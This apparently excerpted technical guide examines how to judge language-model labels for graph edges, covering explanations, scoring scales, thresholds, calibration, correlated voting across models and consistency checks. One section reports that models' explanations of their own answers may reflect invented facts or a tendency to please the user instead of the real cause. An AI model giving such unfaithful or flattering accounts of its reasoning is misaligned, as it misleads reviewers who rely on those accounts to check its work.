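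Reviewers often like explanations whether or not they improve the labels. All the annotators in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025) found the model's labels and explanations extremely helpful, but this measures their experience of the task, not their accuracy. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) found that people agreed more with a model after seeing its explanations, and suggests that they may skip checking because it takes too much effort. It recommends designs that make people engage with the explanation before they accept it. Asking reviewers to record their own label first would be a simple version.

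Checking explanations properly is slow. Experts in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) took about three minutes to check each explanation of a software bug, even though they had the developer's own fix. At that pace, one person would need nearly 120 hours to check the explanations for 2,330 edges.

Using another model to check the explanations would be faster, but the results depend on the question it is given. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three models assess explanations of why a system had denied a request. They passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the stated reasons were true. GPT-6 Luna separated good explanations from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.97 when asked instead whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. On the same question, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only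 0.67. For the viral exposure edge, a similar question would be whether exposure would still affect the test result if infection were held fixed.

Explanations may also help decide which labels people should check. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that the wording of a model's explanations could be used to predict which of its labels for classroom conversations were wrong. Reviewers could then check the suspect labels without seeing the explanations, so they would not be swayed by them.

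### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its label, which is separate from whether the explanation is true. For example, a model might label the edge from smoking to cancer as causal because it has seen the sentence "smoking causes cancer" many times, but give an accurate account of DNA damage as its reason.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers are unlikely to come from real introspection, and may reflect invented facts or a tendency to please the user. It also argues that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit such explanations, so a bad result may not show that an explanation is unfaithful.

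*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more positive result. It tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict the first model's answers in similar cases. Explanations improved predictions for every model tested, though even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. So the explanations contain information about how the models decide, but an explanation can improve predictions without fully describing what caused the answer.

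Reasoning written before the label isn't necessarily more faithful than a justification written after it. The label can depend on the reasoning, but the model could also have determined its answer early and generated reasoning to fit. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reached the same conclusions with reasoning traces as with explanations written for users, and found that more reasoning brought only limited improvement.

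Researchers can check a model's explanation for an edge label fairly directly. Suppose a model rejects the edge from viral exposure to a positive test, with the explanation that the effect goes through infection. A researcher can remove infection from the list of variables, which makes the edge correct, and ask again. If the model still rejects the edge, infection was probably not the only reason for its first answer, or it is applying the wrong definition of a direct cause.

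## Fine-grained scores and the choice of threshold

A yes/no label does not distinguish a barely plausible edge from a certain one. The model can instead rate each edge on a finer scale, such as 0 to 5, or the user can set a threshold afterwards, such as accepting only edges that score at least 4. Either method can be used without the other, though people often conflate them. A yes/no question gives a fine-grained score if the software records the probability of "yes", and the scores on a 0-to-100 scale are coarse if the model only ever answers 90, 95 or 100.

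### Where a score comes from

The simplest score is a number that the model states in its reply. A second kind uses the probabilities behind the reply. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of one), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so software can read off the probability of "yes". On a numerical scale, it can also read the probability of every possible score and take the mean:

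mean score = Σ s × p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of score s. Suppose a model rates two edges from 0 to 5 with these invented probabilities:

| Edge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Infection → positive test | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4.30 |
| Viral exposure → positive test | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 3.00 |

The most likely score is 4 for both edges, so no threshold on that score can separate them. A threshold of 3.5 on the mean would keep the first edge and drop the second.

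*Beyond Yes and No* (Zhuang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) tested finer scales on a related task, ranking documents by their relevance to a search query. It used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on eight datasets. The table gives NDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results are ordered, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer options | Ranked by the written answer | Ranked by the probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|
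| Yes or no | – | 0.477 |
| Three levels of relevance | 0.399 | 0.499 |
| Four levels of relevance | 0.426 | 0.497 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.445 | 0.502 |

The finer scale helped, but using the model's probabilities instead of its written answers helped more. Written answers gave many documents the same score, and on every scale they did worse than the probabilities from a plain yes/no question. Scales up to 0–8 did about as well as 0–4, but performance fell on 0–9 and 0–10. Atreja and colleagues, who found that asking for numerical scores lowered accuracy, also used written scores.

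Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. Users can approximate the mean by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers, though this costs more.

### The mean against the most likely score

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares using the mean score with using the most likely score across four judges, two datasets and several kinds of prompt. The judges assessed pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already picked the better one. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

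The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on one dataset, RewardBench, when the judges scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 9. A tie counts as half a correct verdict.

| Judge | Reasoning first: most likely score | Reasoning first: mean | No reasoning: most likely score | No reasoning: mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
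| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Without reasoning, using the mean of a model's score distribution beat using its most likely score by an average of 7.4 points. With a chain of thought, the lead shrank to 2.3 points, and for Prometheus it almost disappeared. Once a model has argued for one score, it gives the others little probability. Reasoning cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from about 10% of the scale to 4%, which left the mean close to the most likely score.

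Without reasoning, nearly all of the mean's advantage over the most likely score comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie gets half credit, this adds about 3.7 points, close to the actual gain of 4.0.

Jayarao and colleagues found that judges did better when they reasoned first, which seems to conflict with these results, but their judges chose directly between two answers. Reasoning also helped the smaller models when Wang, Zhang and Choi asked for a direct choice. A question about a single edge is more like scoring one answer at a time, so the mean without reasoning seems worth trying there. It may be less useful with recent models that reason before every reply.

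### Which scale to use

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from six benchmarks. Each student and model scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Fractions were allowed, so the scales differed in range rather than in how many answers they permitted.

The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical. Agreement was closest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The best scale varied by benchmark:

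| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Sentence similarity is the closest of these tasks to edge labelling, and the 0–100 scale did best on it. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so small differences mean little. The weak result for 0–10 may also be partly due to the human raters. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women barely changed.

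Someone who plans to set a threshold needs true edges to score higher than false ones. Intraclass correlation doesn't quite test this. If a model scores every edge one point higher than people do, the correlation falls, but the user can correct for the difference by raising the threshold one point.

A threshold chosen on one scale may not work on another. Li, Zhao and colleagues converted each model's scores on three scales to a common range. Agreement between the same model's scores on different scales averaged 0.958 for moral choices but only 0.740 for chatbot answers. A cut at 4 out of 5 could therefore accept different edges from a cut at 80 out of 100.

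*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes a case for finer scales. It counts how often a judge's scores for two answers conflict with its direct comparison of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, conflicts fell from 29.7% with stated scores out of 5 to 26.1% with the mean, and to 24.5% with a 100-point scale. For the 70B version, the mean cut conflicts from 23.3% to 17.1%, but the rate was slightly higher, at 17.9%, with the 100-point scale. Some of this improvement is automatic, because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and finer scores are rarely equal.

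### The strength of an attack or support edge

In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities to score edges. Their system gives the model each pair of arguments in a debate, with three possible labels: attack, support and unrelated. The strength of an edge is the probability of its label minus the combined probability of the other two. The system accepts the edge if its strength exceeds a threshold, ϑ.

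The three probabilities add up to 1, so an edge whose label has probability p has a strength of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The system therefore accepts the edge when p is greater than (1 + ϑ)/2. With ϑ at 0, as in the experiments, the label needs a probability above 0.5. This rule can reject a pair even when a link is likely according to the model's probabilities. If attack has a probability of 0.45, support 0.40 and unrelated 0.15, the system records no edge, although attack and support have a combined probability of 0.85.

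The researchers compared this method with asking the model to state a strength. They used ten debates and Qwen2.5 7B, a small model. In the debate they show in full, nearly all the stated strengths were 0.2, 0.6 or 1, while the computed strengths ranged from 0.06 to 0.98. Computing strengths also produced fewer odd-looking edges. 7% of attacks were on an argument by the same speaker, compared with 18% when the model stated strengths, and 1% of supports were between opponents, compared with 15%.

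This is encouraging, but the study has no human labels for the edges. People sometimes qualify their own arguments or concede a point to an opponent, so these percentages are only a rough sign of error. Both methods linked about 80% of all pairs, which seems far too many. A stricter threshold might not fix this, since about half of the 21 pairs in the published debate had a computed strength above 0.9.

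### Choosing a threshold by cost

To choose a threshold, the user needs pairs labelled by people. The user sorts these pairs by score and calculates precision and recall at each possible cutoff. Duran and colleagues did this for their graph of hospital software. They trained a simple statistical model to produce one score from 22 signals in their pipeline, such as the share of model calls that accepted an edge, and tested it on edges held out of training.

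| Precision | Recall | Edges kept |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 4,792 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 3,623 |
| 0.96 | 0.45 | 2,258 |
| 0.98 | 0.27 | 1,305 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 12 |

The right row depends on how much more harmful a false edge is than a missing one. Moving from 0.90 to 0.95 precision removes about 300 false edges and 870 true ones, so it is worthwhile if a false edge is at least three times as harmful. Moving on to 0.96 removes only about 90 more false edges and nearly 1,300 more true ones, which makes sense only if a false edge is about 14 times as harmful. Wrongly listing a hospital as a customer could mislead a buyer, so the first step may be justified, but the second is harder to defend.

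If the score is a calibrated probability, the user can calculate the threshold directly. Let F be the cost of a false edge and M the cost of a missed one. Accepting an edge with probability p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × M. Accepting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If a false edge is four times as costly as a missed one, the threshold is 0.8.

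When a model states its own scores, there are often few thresholds to choose from. In *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to link high-level software requirements to the detailed ones that implement them. For each candidate pair, the model answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 0 to 1. Most confidences were 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, so thresholds below 0.90 made almost no difference.

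The researchers chose thresholds on one set of requirements and tested them on two others. They used versions of F1 that favour precision, favour recall or weigh the two equally. The version that favours recall selected 0.95, and the other two selected 1.00. With a threshold of 1.00, the results were:

| | Requirements used to choose the threshold | New requirements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision before → after | 0.288 → 0.667 | 0.187 → 0.338 |
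| False links removed | 83% | 67% |
| True links removed | 13% | 27% |

The threshold still helped on the new requirements, but much less. Precision was lower there even without a threshold, and the confidences also separated true links from false ones less well.

The best threshold can also change with the model. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) describes a system that gives a score from 1 to 10 for how well a theme fits a passage. A threshold of 7 worked best when the researchers tuned the system with GPT-4o, but 8 or 9 worked best in the full test with several models. Setting a separate threshold for each theme improved agreement with people, so separate thresholds for edge types such as "attacks" and "supports" may also help.

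### A balanced sample and a sparse graph

A threshold can also fail because edges are more common in the labelled sample than in the graph. Suppose people label 100 linked and 100 unlinked pairs, and a model scores them from 0 to 5. The last two columns apply the same error rates to the 200-node graph, with its 400 edges and 39,400 unlinked pairs.

| Threshold | True edges in sample | False edges in sample | True edges in graph | False edges in graph |
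|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 3 | 95 | 20 | 380 | 7,880 |
| At least 4 | 85 | 5 | 340 | 1,970 |
| 5 | 60 | 1 | 240 | 394 |

If false and missed edges count equally, a threshold of 4 is best in the sample, with 20 errors. In the graph, the same threshold produces 2,030 errors. A threshold of 5 produces 554, and an empty graph would have 400. Using the model at a threshold of 5 is better than leaving the graph empty only if a missed edge counts at least 1.6 times as much as a false one.

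The user can avoid this mistake by weighting the sample before choosing the threshold. Each linked pair in the sample stands for four in the graph, and each unlinked pair stands for 394. But the strictest threshold then depends on a single false edge. One error in 100 unlinked pairs is compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or roughly 10 to 2,100 false edges in the graph. Most of the labelled pairs should therefore be unlinked, as when estimating the number of edges.

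Calibrated probabilities have the same problem. A pair with a 90% chance of being linked in the balanced sample has odds of 9 to 1. The ratio of linked to unlinked pairs is about 98 times lower in the graph than in the sample, so the same score there means a chance of about 8%.

### When wrong edges score as high as right ones

A threshold raises precision only if it keeps a larger share of the true edges than of the false ones. If it keeps half of each, the graph shrinks but the share of false edges stays the same. The false causal edges that Kumar and colleagues found were hard to filter out because the models' stated confidence was high for most of them. Even when agreement across prompts was required, most of the remaining edges were false.

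Because of this limit, Duran and colleagues could reach a precision of 0.99 only for their 12 highest-scoring edges. Below those, correct and incorrect edges could have identical signals.

Good calibration doesn't prevent this problem. A model that gave every pair in the 200-node graph a 1% chance of being linked would be almost perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could pick out the edges. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, separate the two properties by splitting up the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness:

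Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Resolution measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right, so it is the same for every method. The researchers tested a model with 2 billion parameters, mostly on reading-comprehension questions. They compared the model's stated confidence with the predictions of a small classifier, which was trained to use the model's internal state to predict whether an answer was correct.

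| Source of the score | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same figure for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Stated confidence | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Trained classifier | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 |

The classifier and the stated confidence have almost the same Brier score, but only the classifier was much use for choosing which answers to accept. With a threshold of 0.5, it kept 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it kept were correct. Using the stated confidence meant accepting nearly every answer, with a precision of 82%, compared with about 80% correct among all answers. The stated confidence took only eight different values across 10,705 answers. Rescaling could correct the calibration of the classifier's scores, but no rescaling would make the stated confidence better at ranking the answers.

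Moving the threshold can also bring little improvement even when scores rank items well. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests AI tools that check citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidences had an AUROC of 0.927, but they clustered around so few values that the best threshold raised its F1 by only 0.09 points compared with the default threshold of 0.5. The gain was below 0.35 points for seven of the eight tools.

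### Leaving a pair undecided

The user doesn't have to accept or reject every pair. With two thresholds, software can accept the pairs above the upper one, reject those below the lower one, and send the rest to a person. If a review costs R and always gives the right answer, it is worthwhile when

R / M < p < 1 − R / F.

For example, if the penalty is 1 for a review, 5 for a missed edge and 10 for a false edge, people should review the pairs whose probability of having an edge is between 0.2 and 0.9. As the penalty for a review rises, this range narrows and eventually disappears, leaving a single threshold.

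A larger model can replace the reviewer. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) simulated this on 2,100 educational grading decisions with three pairs of small and large models. When the small model's stated confidence fell below a threshold, the large model's grade was used instead. The researchers looked for the threshold that sent the fewest decisions to the large model while keeping kappa within 0.02 of what the large model achieved alone. No threshold met this standard for Gemini Lite, because its stated confidences covered too narrow a range to show which decisions needed the large model.

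A false edge with a score of 1.00 never reaches the reviewer, so random checks are still worthwhile.

Undecided pairs need their own label in the finished graph, like the "uncertain" class that Patel and colleagues used for the Asia graph. A script that stores only accepted edges would record undecided pairs as having no edge.

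## Votes across prompts and models, and checks on the whole graph

A user who doubts a single label can reword the question or ask another model, and accept the edge only if enough answers agree. This works very well if the answers are wrong about different pairs. Take five models that each find 90% of the true edges in the 200-node graph and link 5% of the unlinked pairs. One model adds 1,970 false edges. If the five made their mistakes independently, at least three would link a given unlinked pair 0.12% of the time. A majority vote would then add about 46 false edges and find 397 of the 400 true ones, which would raise precision from 15% to 90%.

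The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that if every voter is right more often than not and votes independently, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Votes from language models, however, are far from independent.

### Nine judges with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As in the Farsi study, the models decided whether a premise implied a hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. The main test had 1,000 items, and the correct label for each was the one most of 100 people chose.

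Kohli marked each model right or wrong on every item and calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated. The average correlation, r, was 0.391, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that k models are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

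At this correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/r, or about 2.6 votes.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four datasets. The first two use premises and hypotheses. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench the better of two responses.

| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single model | Majority if errors were independent |
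|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label. About half of the wrong answers on the 51 items were "contradiction", which would create false attack edges in an argument graph.

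Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the models to reason first lowered it to 1.9. Using one model per family didn't raise it, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Votes from one model under several prompts may be even less independent. In the Farsi study, some models often gave the same wrong label under all eight prompts.

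The items were unusually ambiguous, so these accuracy figures probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary pairs. But ambiguity doesn't account for the shared errors, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Choosing stronger models may make the votes less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies.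 Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since good models would agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong.

A yes/no question about an edge has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The important quantity is therefore how often they are wrong about the same pair of nodes, which Kohli's correlation measures.

Shared mistakes also weaken the common practice of having a second model check the edges. When Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges, the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

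*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the average model, so the paper's conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. Finding the best model takes questions with known answers, so a vote is a sensible choice for someone who has none. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so this result doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the models' combined knowledge covers nearly all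 the answers.

Known answers can also improve how votes are combined. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a majority vote scored 52.2% and the best single model 55.6%, but a model trained to combine the answers reached 60.3%. The trained model used information such as how similar the answers were and how confident each model was. Weighting models by accuracy alone may not be enough, since it raised the accuracy of Kohli's panel on MNLI by only 0.2 points.

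### Requiring agreement before accepting an edge

A project can choose how many models must agree on an edge. The table shows the effect of that choice in the 200-node graph, for three models with the usual error rates. The correlated columns use Kohli's correlation of 0.391 for both kinds of error and extend it from two models to three with a standard distribution, the beta-binomial.

| Models that must agree | Independent: true edges | Independent: false edges | Correlated: true edges | Correlated: false edges |
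|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At least one | 400 | 5,619 | 389 | 3,904 |
| At least two | 389 | 286 | 368 | 1,521 |
| All three | 292 | 5 | 323 | 485 |

If errors were independent, requiring all three models to agree would give a precision of 98%. With correlated errors, the precision is 40%, which is much better than the 15% from one model but still means that most of the accepted edges are false. The two-of-three rule has a precision of 19%, only slightly better than a single model.

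*ChronoMedKG* (Ahmed, Firoozbakht and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of diseases, symptoms, drugs and genes. Two or three models read each medical document, and a program kept an edge only if at least two of them had extracted it from that document. About 13 million extractions became 460,497 edges, or 3.5% as many. The share of extractions accepted was higher, at least 7%, because each edge merges at least two matching extractions.

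The program also counted two names as the same if their spelling was at least 80% similar. This allows for harmless variants, but "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" are about 93% similar, so two models could appear to agree when they had named different diseases.

When the researchers compared the graph's ages of onset for 2,563 diseases with a reference database, they judged 7.3% to be wrong. Another 42% fell outside the reference range, but the researchers attributed most of these mismatches to differences in detail. The paper mentions rules requiring one, two or three models but doesn't report accuracy for each, so the 7.3% doesn't show how much the second model helped. A three-model rule would have removed many diseases from the graph, because the edges for 39% of diseases apparently came from only two models.

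A majority vote among models is a weaker check when one of them accepts nearly every edge. Das and colleagues accepted an edge in their clinical graph if at least two of three models validated it, and had no human labels to check the result. One of the three, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had also extracted the edges, and its reported accuracy was 98% to 100%. If that figure is the share of edges it accepted, as the lack of human labels suggests, the rule in effect required approval from only one of the other two models.

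For directed edges, it helps to count votes on existence and direction separately. Kitson and Constantinou found that their models' responses often split on whether an edge existed, and did so more often than the statistical algorithms. *CauTion* (2026) estimates a model's accuracy on each question from 30 pairs on which statistical algorithms agree, then assumes the same accuracy for pairs on which they disagree. This seems optimistic, since disputed pairs are probably harder. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of items when it was unanimous and 63.1% when it was not.

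### Rules the whole graph must obey

Some mistakes show up only when the labels are put together. Which rules apply depends on the relation.

| Relation | Must hold in both directions | Can form a cycle | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same product | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Earlier than | No | No | Yes |
| Directly causes | No | Not in most causal graphs | No |
| Attacks | No | Yes | No |

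Symmetry is the easiest rule to test. If a model labels listing A as a match for listing B but not B as a match for A, one of the labels is wrong. Finding this error requires querying each pair in both orders. Judges that compare two answers can be tested the same way. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) had one judge compare every pair of answers in both orders and score each answer separately if the verdicts conflicted.

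Applying the wrong rule creates errors. A program that treated direct causation as transitive would add the false edge from viral exposure to a positive test. A ban on cycles can also be wrong when two things affect each other over time, as anxiety and insomnia might. Causal graphs often handle this by giving each variable a separate node for each point in time.

### What a cycle proves

Suppose a model asserts these three edges:

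viral exposure → infection → positive test → viral exposure.

If cycles are impossible, at least one edge in a three-edge cycle must be false. The cycle doesn't show which one, because removing any of the three would break it. More than one may be false.

Knowing how reliable each label was can narrow the search. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances that the three edges are correct before anyone notices the cycle, and assume that the errors are independent. The cycle rules out only the case in which all three are correct, so the chance that edge i is false becomes

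(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p₁p₂p₃).

If each edge had a 90% chance of being correct before the cycle was found, each now has a 37% chance of being false, and the cycle gives no reason to suspect one more than another. If the chances were 95%, 90% and 60%, the weakest edge now has an 82% chance of being false. This calculation requires well-calibrated confidence figures, which models often fail to provide. A person who knows that tests don't cause exposure can spot the false edge immediately, using knowledge that the cycle doesn't provide.

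### How often models contradict themselves

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested models on time and space by looking for cycles in their answers. The models compared every two items in a set, such as the dates of 20 creative works or the positions of 20 US cities, and each answer became a directed edge. The smallest number of edges whose removal would eliminate every cycle is hard to compute, so the researchers approximately ranked the nodes, counted the edges that ran against the ranking, and divided this count by the number of pairs. Since the models compared each pair in both orders, a score of 100% means that half of the answers ran against the ranking.

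| Model | Creative works by date | Cities, east–west | Cities, north–south |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 82.2% | 25.5% |

GPT-4o's 4.2% is eight of its 380 answers. Many models did worse on east–west comparisons because they mishandled negative longitudes, such as −82 and −91.

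For kinship, the models received 10 relations among 11 people and had to infer the rest. Lin and colleagues scored the answers against the correct family tree, so the results are ordinary error rates. They ranged from 2.0% for o4-mini to 84.3% for DeepSeek-V2-16B. DeepSeek-R1 described one person as both a great-grandfather and a grandmother, a contradiction that a program could detect without access to the correct tree.

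A low average rate of inconsistency can hide a few very inconsistent cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For each document, the researchers counted how many of the 56 possible groups of three summaries formed a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. When the models judged coherence, the average rate of cycles ranged from 0.8% to 4.1%. But across the four qualities they judged, between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle.

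A document is counted if just one of its 56 groups forms a cycle, so that range makes the problem look worse than it is. The worst document is more worrying because, with Mistral Small as the judge, 30.4% of its groups formed cycles, more than the 25% expected from coin flips. That document accounted for about a quarter of Mistral's coherence cycles.

Automatic repair didn't help much. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest comparisons needed to remove the cycles. Compared with counting wins, this brought the ranking slightly closer to the human one for one judge, moved it slightly further away for another, and made no difference for the other two. They recommend sending the inconsistent documents to people instead. Repair worked better when Lin and colleagues tested it on the true map of US states with a few edges reversed at random, but models' mistakes are often systematic.

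Another option is to discard inconsistent graphs. Huang, Sun and Yang had GPT-5 compare 20 models' answers to 80 questions, each asked in five wordings, which produced 400 graphs of which model beat which. Rankings based on the half of the graphs with the fewest short cycles were closer to a public leaderboard than rankings based on all of them. Their average distance from it was 0.056 instead of 0.068, where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means reversed ones. The filter helped in only five of eight subjects, and a project with only one graph can't use it.

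### Why a consistent graph can still be wrong

These rules test only whether the edges are consistent with one another, so a graph with false edges can pass. An empty graph breaks none of them. Reversing every arrow in a graph without cycles creates no cycles. A product graph that puts every listing in one cluster is symmetric and transitive. Lin and colleagues imagine a model that places every country at the North Pole, each covering one square metre, without contradicting itself.

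Real models come close to this. When Mistral judged the coherence of summaries, only 4.1% of its groups of three formed cycles, but its ranking had almost no relation to the human one (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match). When Kumar and colleagues offered Llama-3.3-70B three possible answers per pair, it named the first variable as the cause for nearly every pair in Munin1. If the script generated the pairs in the order of a fixed list of variables, all those arrows would run from earlier variables to later ones, so the graph would have no cycles but thousands of false edges.

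### Using agreement to order the review

Agreement is more useful for deciding what people should check first than for deciding what to accept. It was also the best of the confidence signals that Kumar and colleagues compared. In the correlated example above, the three models' edges fall into these groups:

| Models that assert the edge | Edges to check | True edges among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three | 808 | 323 (40%) |
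| Exactly two | 1,080 | 44 (4%) |
| Exactly one | 2,405 | 21 (1%) |

Reviewers who check the 808 unanimous edges will find 323 true ones. With a single model, they would have to check 2,330 edges to find 360 true ones. The next group takes about 24 checks per true edge, so many projects might reasonably stop after the unanimous edges.

The opposite approach, sending experts the pairs on which models disagree, makes sense when the aim is to correct labels or improve unclear rules. In Kohli's main test, reviewing the 681 disputed items would have caught about 90% of the majority's errors. But in a sparse graph, the unanimous edges include hundreds of false ones, which would all stay in the finished graph if no one checked them.

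Edges that break a rule should also go near the front of the queue. If several cycles share only the edge from the positive test to viral exposure, that edge is the natural one to check first, because removing it would break them all.
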